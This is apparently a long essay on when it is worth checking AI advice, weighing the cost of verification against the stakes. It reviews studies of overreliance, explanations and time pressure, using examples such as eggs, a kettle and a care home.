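Suppose the shopper's advisor recommends a box of free-range eggs and gives three reasons: the code on the shell is 1, free-range farms must give hens access to open-air runs in normal conditions, and the farm has good reviews. Each reason links to a page that supports it.

She can't tell from the list whether anything is missing, and the list would look the same whichever step had lost the housing order. A well-cited answer can still rest on a one-sided selection of sources. *DeepTRACE* found that deep-research tools could cite their sources thoroughly and still give highly one-sided answers to questions on which people disagree.

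The list also doesn't show her why the advisor chose that box. Perhaps she mentioned last week that she usually buys the brand, and the recommendation would have been different if she hadn't. All three reasons could be true and relevant without having affected the choice. To find out, she would have to ask again with her mention of the brand removed, as the researchers did with their hints. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, as *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* points out, she might have to repeat both versions several times to separate the effect of the brand from chance.

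### A moral advisor that shows its steps

CREA, Kim and Ahn's artificial moral advisor, shows much more of its working than an ordinary chatbot. Users type a dilemma into a web page and watch the system go through up to 20 steps, each with its own card. They can replay the consultation later or export it as a spreadsheet.

In the first six steps, CREA forms an initial judgment, retrieves ethical principles and compares the two. If they conflict, it uses the next nine steps to explore alternatives and score the considerations for and against each candidate judgment. At step 16, it adopts a judgment if the score for it exceeds the score against it by at least 30 points, a rule that anyone can check. For example, 80 points for and 45 against is enough, because the difference is 35. If the difference is less than 30, CREA goes on to another round of adjustment. It reviews the result in the last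 three steps.

The multi-model version consults five models from different companies at five of the steps. One model drafts a response, the others write their own, and the first combines them into a single analysis, identifying which model contributed each view. The user can therefore see disagreements that a single answer would hide, if the combined analysis includes them. She can also see the scores used in the 30-point rule. But a language model produced those scores, so a score of 80 may not be sensible even if the subtraction is correct.

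If the initial judgment and the retrieved principles agree at step 5, CREA writes its conclusion and skips to the final review, so the consultation has nine steps and no search for alternatives. This could easily happen with the eggs, because "buy free-range" is an obvious first judgment for someone who cares about hens, and a principle against causing harm would seem to support it. The shopper could see from the cards that CREA had skipped this search, but she might take that as a sign that the case was simple.

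More importantly, CREA mostly searches for moral principles. In the version that Kim and Ahn tested, it could search a knowledge base drawn from two online encyclopedias of philosophy, as well as its own past cases. Neither is likely to mention a housing order for poultry. Unless the shopper or one of the models mentioned the order, she could read a careful discussion of the hens on every card and still wrongly believe they were outdoors.

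Kim and Ahn ran each of four versions of the system 500 times on a set of 20 dilemmas. The most elaborate version scored 4.83 out of 5 for how well it justified its advice, compared with about 4.63 for a single model working through the same steps. The five language models gave these scores, and no users took part. Kim and Ahn say the idea that CREA helps people judge better is still a hypothesis.

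### Hidden defaults in moral advice

A language model's advice can favour one kind of response across many cases without this being visible in any single answer. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared advice from four models with the most popular suitable comment on each of 11,565 posts in a Reddit forum about relationships. The models received only the text of each post, with no instructions about how to respond.

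The models used words such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as human commenters did, so they seem to have noticed many of the same problems. But they were much less likely to tell anyone to act. Commenters used roughly five expressions that urged or permitted action for every one that offered sympathy or reassurance, while the models used about four expressions of sympathy or reassurance for every one that urged or permitted action. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the qualifying comments favoured leaving, many of them about abuse or threats to safety, the models recommended leaving at about half the human rate. The gap widened as commenters agreed more, though it should have narrowed if the models were cautious only in unclear cases.

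The forum's voting system rewards blunt answers, and its members tend to assume that people who leave have money and somewhere to go. It is not a standard of good advice, and van Nuenen doesn't treat it as one. The models' restraint may sometimes be wiser, but it is also a moral position, and a user who receives a single reply has no reason to notice it. In one of van Nuenen's examples, a man resents that he will have to pay for most of a house and wonders whether to leave his girlfriend. The model thanks him for sharing his feelings and suggests that he reflect on his priorities and communicate openly. None of this is false or irrelevant, but the reply doesn't mention that it gives more weight to talking than to leaving, or that it has skipped the question of whether he is being selfish, which is where the top human comment begins.

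A model can choose what matters even earlier, when it describes the problem. A 19-year-old woman wrote that her boyfriend insisted on weekends with his family, although he knew that large groups made her severely anxious. Four models categorized the same post. One chose "boundary violations", and the others chose labels about family conflict, family disapproval or unequal effort. A model that treats the problem as a family conflict will probably suggest a compromise, while one that treats it as a violated boundary may not. The models agreed on the category for only 17.8% of the posts.

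Van Nuenen suggests that safety training and the mix of texts the models learned from may contribute to their caution, but the study doesn't separate these causes. It also used small or low-cost models and measured advice mainly by counting words and phrases, so we can't tell from it how the most capable chatbots would respond. The woman could ask her advisor whether it had considered that she might leave, and she would probably get a relevant answer, but she would have to think of the question first.

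## How long does checking take, and when is it worth the time?

Opening a source or asking a follow-up question takes time, and if the advice was right anyway, the user gets little for it. Whether a check is worth making depends on the chance that the advice is wrong (p), the chance that the check would catch the error (d), the loss the user would avoid by catching it (L) and the cost of the time (c). Checking pays when

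p × d × L > c

The left side is what the check saves on average. This is a simplification, but it shows why the same person might sensibly accept one recommendation at once and spend a whole evening checking another.

### A kettle and a care home

A man asks an AI advisor which kettle to buy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the advice is wrong, and that wrong advice would leave him £20 worse off. If he reads reviews for 15 minutes, he has a 50% chance of noticing an error. The check would save him 0.1 × 0.5 × £20 = £1 on average. If he values his time at £16 an hour, those 15 minutes are worth £4, so he should buy the kettle without checking.

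His sister asks the same advisor to recommend a care home for their father. The chances are the same, but a bad choice would cost the family £20,000 in fees and the expense of moving him again. Five hours of checking would save 0.1 × 0.5 × £20,000 = £1,000 on average, and would cost her £80. (All these figures are invented.)

Dividing c by d × L gives the error rate at which checking breaks even. For the kettle it is £4 ÷ £10, or 40%, so the man should check only if he thinks the advisor is wrong at least that often. For the care home it is £80 ÷ £10,000, or 0.8%, so the advisor would have to be right more than 99 times in 100 for it to make sense for his sister to skip the check.

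L is usually less than the full harm from bad advice, because catching an error doesn't give you a better answer. If the man learns that the kettle leaks, he still has to find another one.

### How much does a check catch?

It is easy to overestimate how often checking catches an error. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Each person saw three answers from an AI assistant, two of which broke a requirement listed beside the answer. For example, one answer proposed a smart lock that would take two weeks to install when the limit was one week. People who received the answer straight away read it for an average of 81 seconds before they began to evaluate it, and they named the planted error in 38% of the faulty answers. People who first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences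 read for 55 seconds and named the error in 30%, although this difference in detection could be due to chance.

Those errors were visible without opening a source. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a statement that contradicted its source. The pilot was too small to give a precise rate, but if d were 0.05 rather than 0.5, checking the kettle would save the man 10p on average instead of £1.

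Professional work takes longer to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished attempt. If experts reviewed every attempt, even an AI that worked instantly could make them at most about 3.7 times faster.

Longer checks catch more errors, but each extra minute usually adds less than the one before. Lijo uses a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects. If an error is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). When κ is 5 minutes, a five-minute check catches 63% of errors, a ten-minute check 86% and a fifteen-minute check 95%.

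The formula also gives a point at which to stop checking. In Lijo's example, an error that gets through takes 600 minutes to fix later, and one that the user catches takes 10, so catching it saves 590 minutes. The first minute of checking has about a one in five chance of finding an error if there is one. That minute is therefore worth spending if p × 590 ÷ 5 is more than 1, where p is the chance that the advice contains an error, so p must be above about 0.85%. Further minutes are worth spending until the chance that the advice contains an error the user hasn't caught falls to 0.85%. That takes about 12 minutes if the advisor is wrong 10% of the time, and less than one minute if it is wrong 1% of the time.

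The user facing a 10% error rate and the user facing a 1% rate both let errors through in about 0.85% of cases. The more accurate advisor saves the second user 11 minutes but doesn't improve her decisions. With the same stakes, fewer errors get through only if the advisor becomes so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time, or if checking becomes quicker. The exact result depends on the assumed curve, and Lijo reports that it doesn't hold for others.

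### Searching for what is missing

Suppose the care-home advisor lists 12 facts and links each to a source. At two minutes each, the sister can check them all in 24 minutes. To check for omissions, she would have to look at documents the advisor didn't mention, such as inspection reports, local news and other homes' contracts. If there are 200 of these and each takes three minutes, the search will take 10 hours. At £16 an hour, checking the list costs £6.40 and searching for omissions costs £160.

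There are often many candidates, even if fewer than 200. In Amani and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 pages per prompt, which would take more than two hours to read at three minutes each.

Even ten hours of checking could be worth it for the care home, since the average saving might still be £1,000. That much checking could never be worth it for the kettle, because the man would spend £160 worth of his time to save £20, even if he knew that the advisor had omitted something important and was certain to find it. A two-minute search might still be reasonable, since it would take about 50p worth of his time.

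The sister also learns less per hour from searching for omissions than from checking listed facts. She can usually tell within two minutes whether a source supports a listed fact. But suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that one of the 200 documents contains something that would change her mind. She spends five hours reading 100 of them in no particular order and finds nothing. If she would have recognised the important document, the chance that it is among the rest is now about 5%.

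### When the deadline is too close

So far the sister has had as much time as she was willing to spend. Suppose instead that the hospital wants her answer by tomorrow morning and she has only two free hours this evening. The five-hour check would still save £1,000 on average for £80 worth of her time, but she doesn't have five hours. Her brother had time to check the advice about the kettle, but was right not to. Both may accept the advice unchecked, but only she would benefit from a later deadline or a quicker way to check.

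She can still do part of the check. If five hours would give her a 50% chance of catching an error, then on Lijo's curve two hours would give her about 24%. Those two hours would save £480 on average and cost £32. The three hours she doesn't have would save roughly another £500, so it would also be worth asking the hospital for an extra day.

People seem to hand more of their work to AI when they have less time. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. The researchers estimated that AI saved people in the one-hour group an average of 45% of the steps they would have needed without it, compared with 31% in the four-hour group. The study doesn't show that the extra reliance was a mistake, since someone with an hour to finish may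 be right to delegate more.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The user rarely knows p. She could estimate it by checking the advisor's recommendations and counting the errors, but she would need many cases to establish that the error rate is low. By Lijo's rule of thumb, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below a given threshold if she finds no errors in n cases, where n is 3 divided by the threshold. The threshold for the care home was 0.8%, so she would need to check about 375 recommendations and find them all correct. An organisation might manage this by checking a sample of its cases, but one person doesn't choose enough care homes to do so.

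Someone who has to guess an advisor's error rate is usually safer guessing too high. In Lijo's example, a person who believes the advisor is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of work per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the time lost to extra errors is counted. A person who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses about 7 minutes to unnecessary checking. These figures apply when both people still do some checking.

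Lijo tested part of this on AI models that reviewed other models' financial summaries. When told that 30% of the summaries contained a wrong figure, the reviewer let none through. When told that the rate was 3%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of them. The reviewer's instructions stated the costs of checking and of an error. People seldom have either figure, so the experiment is weak evidence about them.

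Moral losses are hard to price. The shopper who wanted to help hens may be only a few pence worse off if she buys the wrong eggs, but money isn't what she cares about. If p is 0.1, d is 0.5 and a check costs £4, the check is worthwhile if avoiding the mistake is worth more than £80 to her. She may find it easier to decide whether it is than to put a price on the mistake. Lijo similarly reports the price at which a decision would change, rather than choosing a price for everyone. But a person who thinks that some wrongs shouldn't be traded against money will reject the question in either form. Where two advisors differ only in how they weigh a hen's health against its freedom, p and d have no clear meaning.

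Someone else may also bear the loss. The father, not his daughter, will live in the care home. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft, which contains two wrong figures. One checks it, corrects the figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst appears to have saved 28 minutes, but whoever relies on the figures will bear the loss. Anyone who counts only their own losses, including an official who reviews AI recommendations about other people, will check too little.

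Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen from those that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 for those without GPT-4, but only 60% of them reached the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Lijo, who reanalysed the study, calculated that the AI saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

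Checking can also benefit other people. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) models a population in which people can find something out for themselves, ask an AI and accept its answer, or ask and then check. In one example, a correct answer is worth 1, finding it out subtracts 0.3 and checking subtracts 0.1. Once the AI is right more than about 86% of the time, an individual does better by not checking. But checkers write correct information, which later AI models learn from. In the model, easy checking raises the average payoff from 0.70 to 0.86, provided that the checkers write enough to keep the AI that accurate. A person deciding whether to spend ten minutes checking a source has no reason to count this benefit.

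### Who can afford to check?

Valuing people's time at their wage can understate how hard it is for lower-paid people to find time to check. By that measure, five hours cost £60 for someone who earns £12 an hour and £240 for someone who earns £48, which implies that the lower-paid person should check more. But the man who was minding a toddler while he applied for benefits can't get a free hour by giving up £12. He would have to find childcare, lose sleep or miss a shift. He may have to wait until late evening for 15 uninterrupted minutes, and the deadline may have passed by then.

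The same man may also have more to lose. A £20 mistake that one household barely notices can leave another short of food at the end of the week. Wealthier people who lack the time or expertise to check can pay an accountant or a solicitor to do it. So the people with the highest effective L may also have the highest c.

The error rate may also vary between users. *Alignment Debt* (2025) says that checking AI output takes time and mental effort, and that the output is less dependable in settings that the training data cover poorly. People in those settings have to check more to be equally confident. The paper also cites a large survey in which AI users in emerging economies were more likely than those in advanced economies to worry about accuracy. Following the advice to "always check" therefore takes much more time and effort for some users than for others.

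### Overreliance as a choice about effort

People may not weigh the time checking takes when they decide whether to check. By 2022, many experiments had found that people followed wrong AI recommendations, and that adding an explanation didn't help. Researchers often blamed cognitive biases. For example, an explanation might make the AI seem trustworthy regardless of its content.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. They suggested that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because checking them was often about as much work as doing the task alone. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who were asked which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested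 an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. Tracing a path through a large maze is far less work than solving it, so the highlighting lowered c a great deal. People over-relied more when the researchers wrote out the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it was highlighted. Raising the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, which raises L, also reduced overreliance. In one version the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed the wrong advice, though only 15 people saw this version.

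These results fit the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort, but mazes are an unusually favourable test of it. Each maze has one right exit, and the highlighted path always showed the AI's mistake by crossing a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were low and that real explanations are less reliable. The sister's care-home advisor can't give her such a clear sign that its reasoning is wrong.

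*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's recommendation. The explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer. If an AI gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that confirms it, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the words that led to that label, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to check it.

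Fok and Weld's paper lists 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the outcomes had been published.

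Fok and Weld also give an example that helps explain omissions. Suppose a maze has three exits, and the AI says which is nearest and draws the path to it. The user can confirm that the path works, but not that it is shorter than the paths to the other exits. They predict that this explanation wouldn't help, but that showing the shortest path to all three exits would. Even then, the user would have to trust that each path was the shortest to its exit. Similarly, an advisor that compared three care homes would be easier to check than one that described only the home it recommended, but the user couldn't tell from the comparison whether the advisor had overlooked a fourth.

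### Later tests

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how long checks took and how accurate they were. They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had extracted from news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's explanation of whether the answer was right.

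| What people saw | Average time per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the underlying difference in d is large. Working back from these averages, people caught roughly 75% of the wrong answers with the full article, 80% with the paragraphs and only 40% with the explanation. Compared with the paragraphs, the explanation saved about eight seconds but halved the chance of catching an error. This supports Fok and Weld's distinction, since the paragraphs gave people something to check against, while the explanation mostly gave them another verdict. But the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation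 might do better. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were more accurate than those with the explanation.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier study by Si and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made people faster at checking facts but led them to accept wrong answers that seemed convincing.

Explanations can still help specialists. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists who received explanations with the AI's output identified lung lesions more precisely than those who received only the output. This comparison doesn't show whether they also did better than the AI would have alone, which is Fok and Weld's standard.

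Dividing a long check into short ones can also make it easier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* examines when a series of small checks can establish an answer that a single large check couldn't with the same effort, but it warns that dividing the work creates new chances for error. If the sister does each of her 12 two-minute checks correctly 95% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she will finish the whole list without a mistake only about 54% of the time.

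## Do people check, and what does time pressure change?

In everyday searching, people seldom open the sources an AI answer cites, though that is the simplest way to check it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on 900 American adults who let researchers track their browsing throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and they clicked on a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to pages with one.

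They had links to choose from, since 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits) than when there wasn't (15%). But the searches differed too. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "what" or "why", but for only 8% of one- or two-word searches. Someone who asks a question may find the answer on the results page without having to click, unlike someone who types a shop's name to get to its website.

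The 1% figure probably misses some checking. Pew Research Center counted only the next page someone visited, so a person who ran a second search and then opened an official notice would not count as having clicked a source. The researchers also obtained the summaries by repeating the searches in April, and kept at most three links from each. On the other hand, people may open a link just to read more, not to check anything. The figures also cover only Google's short summaries, and people may treat a long conversation with a chatbot differently.

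Even an accurate figure of 1% wouldn't show that people check too little. Someone who wants to know an actor's age loses almost nothing by accepting a wrong answer, so by the same calculation as for the kettle, checking isn't worth a minute. Pew's figures don't separate such searches from questions about medicines or benefits, or show who was in a hurry. Researchers have tested the effects of time pressure by imposing it in experiments.

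### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. Each person judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on many of the others.

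The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advisor's. In its basic form, the formula is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advisor's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always lies between 0 and 1. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. A difference this large would be unlikely if the countdown had no effect (p = 0.017).

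In practice the effect is small. Suppose a pathologist's first estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%. With a weight of 0.48 on the AI's estimate, her final estimate is 29.6%, and with 0.54 it is 30.8%. The difference is 1.2 percentage points, in a task where people working alone were off by about 14 points on average.

A small shift can still matter near a cut-off. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist estimates 20% and the AI estimates 30%, the extra weight would move her final estimate from 24.8% to 25.4%, enough to change the decision. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often someone whose own estimate was on the correct side of 25% then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 judgments without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it.

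When people crossed the line in this way, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though no more frequent. But with only 19 cases in each condition and a lot of variation among them, the difference in error could easily be due to chance.

The AI also made people more accurate overall. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

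| | No countdown | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

People who had the AI's help but only ten seconds did slightly better than people who worked alone for as long as they liked. So giving the AI's estimates more weight when rushed may have been reasonable, even though some of them were bad.

It is also uncertain how much of the 0.48 or the 0.54 reflects the AI's influence. Participants made their first estimate two weeks earlier, and people who judge the same image twice often give different numbers even without advice. Rushed judgments probably vary more, which could by itself raise the measured weight. Rosbach and colleagues add that a countdown on each image doesn't reproduce the time pressure in a real laboratory, which comes from having many cases to get through.

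### Accepting a wrong answer without any time limit

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They tested for it with puzzles that tempt people towards a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Someone given the wrong answer can find the error with two additions, so these puzzles are a good test of whether people check when checking is quick.

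In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles with no time limit, and 238 of them could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People with access to the AI were also more confident in their answers (77%, compared with 65% for those without it), although about half of its answers were wrong.

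The 79.8% overstates the harm the AI did. People without it got more than half the puzzles wrong, and the AI's wrong answer was the one that already tempted them, so some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake without it. The share of puzzles solved is a better measure. People without the AI solved 45.8%, while those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access to the AI therefore raised the share solved by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong.

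"Surrender" is also a strong word for what Shaw and Nave observed, because they recorded people's answers but not what people thought about before answering. Some may have copied the AI's answer without reading the explanation. Others may have read the explanation and found it convincing, which would mean they relied on the AI but didn't defer to it. Either way, they missed the mistake despite having as much time as they wanted.

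### Puzzles with a 30-second limit

Shaw and Nave then ran a similar experiment with 485 people, about half of whom had 30 seconds for each puzzle. People with the time limit followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people with no limit. If lack of time were the main reason for following wrong advice, the time limit should have made people follow it more often. People with the limit also followed correct advice less, at 67.4% compared with 80.3%, and consulted the AI slightly less often. Some of them probably ran out of time before entering an answer, and Shaw and Nave counted unanswered puzzles as wrong.

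The time limit made people worse at solving puzzles. On a puzzle that everyone had to solve without the AI, 46.9% of people with no time limit answered correctly, compared with 32.6% of those with 30 seconds. This matters for checking because a person who rejects the AI's answer still has to find their own.

Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of all their experiments shows how this worked out when people consulted the AI and it was wrong. Without the time limit, people rejected the advice and found the right answer in about 18% of such cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in about 6%. With the limit, the figures were 6.2% and 13.8%. So people in a hurry rejected wrong advice almost as often, but most of those who rejected it had nothing better to put in its place. (These shares imply slightly more following under the limit than the 72.3% above, perhaps because the two analyses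 treated unanswered puzzles differently.)

Shaw and Nave report the same data as evidence that time pressure increases cognitive surrender. They estimate that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of following a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. Those odds can rise even if people follow the advice no more often, if fewer of those who reject it solve the puzzle. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03, which is almost no effect, to 9.88.

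Using the AI was often a good decision for people in a hurry. Under the time limit, those who consulted it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with 32.6% for the puzzle without AI. On these averages, they would solve more puzzles with the AI than without it as long as it was wrong less than about 65% of the time. Without the time limit, that threshold is about 56%. The comparison is rough, because people chose whether to consult the AI, and those who did may have already been worse at such puzzles. But it suggests that time pressure makes even a poor advisor more useful, which is a reason other than bias to rely on it more.

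### Moral decisions in four seconds

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) put 36 Belgian military cadets and officers in the role of a drone pilot deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. In the morally difficult scenarios, an attack was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, but holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. In some trials, an AI recommended a decision after they had looked at the details.

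Salatino and colleagues expected people to rely more on the AI when they had only four seconds. Participants attacked in about 60% of the difficult scenarios, compared with 96% when an attack was clearly justified and 2% when it clearly wasn't. But the researchers report no effect of either the time limit or the AI on these decisions, and they don't report how often people followed the AI's recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show whether people in a hurry are more likely to accept moral advice.

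People did feel less responsible under time pressure, according to ratings they gave from −100 to 100 after each decision. In the difficult scenarios, the average fell from 73.8 with 15 seconds to 70.3 with 4 seconds. Across all scenarios, it was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. Salatino and colleagues take the lower ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that time pressure can lead to overreliance. That doesn't follow, because a person can feel less responsible without having followed any advice, and could reasonably feel that way because they had only four seconds. The differences are also small on a 200-point scale. Still, if people who feel less responsible also care less about avoiding a mistake, they would have less reason to check.

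### Earlier results, and a longer deadline

Earlier experiments on time pressure had mixed results. Salatino and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. People caught fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. In a 2022 experiment by Rieger and Manzey, people screened X-rays of luggage in 4.5 or 9 seconds. According to Salatino and colleagues, the shorter time affected performance with or without a decision aid, and people agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. But Rosbach and colleagues cite the same experiment as one in which people relied less on the aid when time was short.

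Padmakumar and colleagues cite several papers, including *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (Swaroop et al., 2024), as evidence that people rely on tools more under time pressure. They then studied developers who had either one hour or four, to see whether their new measure of reliance would detect the expected increase. It did, but the study is not a strong independent test of the effect because its design assumed the effect was real.

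Their study is still useful because a one-hour limit is more like an ordinary deadline than a four-second countdown is. Developers with one hour used the AI's output with little or no change in 25.6% of the classified interactions, compared with 11.9% for developers with four hours. The developers with four hours also rejected the output more often (22.8% compared with 15.6%), as one would expect if people with more time looked at it more critically. But the researchers didn't record how much of the output was wrong, so some of the extra rejections may have been of good code.

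### Taking longer when more is at stake

If people follow wrong advice because they are short of time, those who take longer should catch more errors. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, compared people who had more reason to take their time with people who had less. He asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of the listed symptoms. Participants first judged 40 pictures alone, then judged them again with advice from an AI that diagnosed 28 of the 40 correctly.

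Johnson told some participants that the disease was mild and offered them a £1.50 bonus for accurate diagnoses. The others read that it was life-threatening and stood to lose a £4.50 bonus. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.) With the AI's help, participants in the higher-stakes group took longer over each picture but were no more accurate overall. When the AI was wrong, they gave the wrong diagnosis more often than the other group did.

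This result is uncertain because it comes from only 52 people and the difference in overreliance was small to medium (r = 0.27). Johnson also analyzed just the cases where a participant had been right alone and the AI was wrong. The typical participant kept the correct answer in 42% of these cases when the stakes were lower and 33% when they were higher, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The two groups gave similar ratings of how important the diagnosis was, so the stakes may not have felt very different. Participants in the higher-stakes group also needed 90% accuracy to keep their full bonus, compared with 75% for the others, and the higher target may itself have made them rely on the AI.

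In Johnson's low-stakes group, people who took longer to decide were more likely to stick to a correct answer when the AI disagreed. The odds of doing so were about three times as high (3.09) for each standard deviation of extra time. In the higher-stakes group, that figure is multiplied by 0.32, which gives 0.99, or no relationship. This suggests only that extra time no longer helped, which is a weaker conclusion than Johnson's claim that people increasingly deferred to wrong advice as they took longer. Even in the low-stakes group, extra time didn't simply improve judgment, since people who took longer were also more likely to reject the AI when it was right.

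He also didn't assign the decision times. People tend to take longer over pictures they find difficult, and they may have good reason to doubt their own answers on those pictures.

Johnson's finding seems to conflict with the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which a larger bonus reduced overreliance. The tasks may explain the difference. People can find out for certain whether a path leads out of a maze, but looking longer at a block creature's slightly bent posture might not make them any surer that it is a symptom. Johnson suggests that such uncertainty, combined with pressure to be right, may lead people to defer to the AI.

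Shaw and Nave also found that people could judge AI advice much better without being given more time. In an experiment with 450 people and no time limit, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who had neither the money nor the feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they weren't just distrusting everything it said.

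Even so, they followed most of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Feedback is harder than money to provide outside an experiment. Participants learned from it within minutes that the AI could be wrong, but the shopper may never find out that the supposedly free-range hens were kept indoors.

### Getting used to direct answers

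How people have used an AI in the past may also affect whether they notice its mistakes. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared three kinds of help from a chatbot: instructions for doing the task, the answer alone, and both together. The man with the benefit claim, for example, could ask a chatbot which benefit to apply for, or how to work that out from his rent and savings. The direct answer would save him time, but if he worked it out himself, he would see which facts the result depended on and might notice that one was out of date.

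*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), a short policy article, reports that direct answers from AI were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article gives no sample size or effect size, so this is more a reason for concern than a measurement.

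A long run of correct answers can justify spending less time on checks, but it doesn't explain why people would miss an obvious error, which takes hardly any time to notice. If Spatola is right, people who save time by taking direct answers may gradually lose the habit of looking at them critically, and having more time wouldn't necessarily restore it.

### What would people do with more time?

Extra time helps only if people use it to look for evidence against the advice and can recognise that evidence when they find it. Suppose the man with the benefit claim looks for such evidence in 30% of cases. If he looks, ten minutes give him a 50% chance of finding it, and if he finds it, he has an 80% chance of understanding that it undermines the advice. His overall chance of catching an error is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12%. If twenty minutes would raise his chance of finding the evidence to 75%, his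 overall chance goes up to 18%. But if he kept to ten minutes and looked in 60% of cases, it would be 24%. (These figures are invented.)

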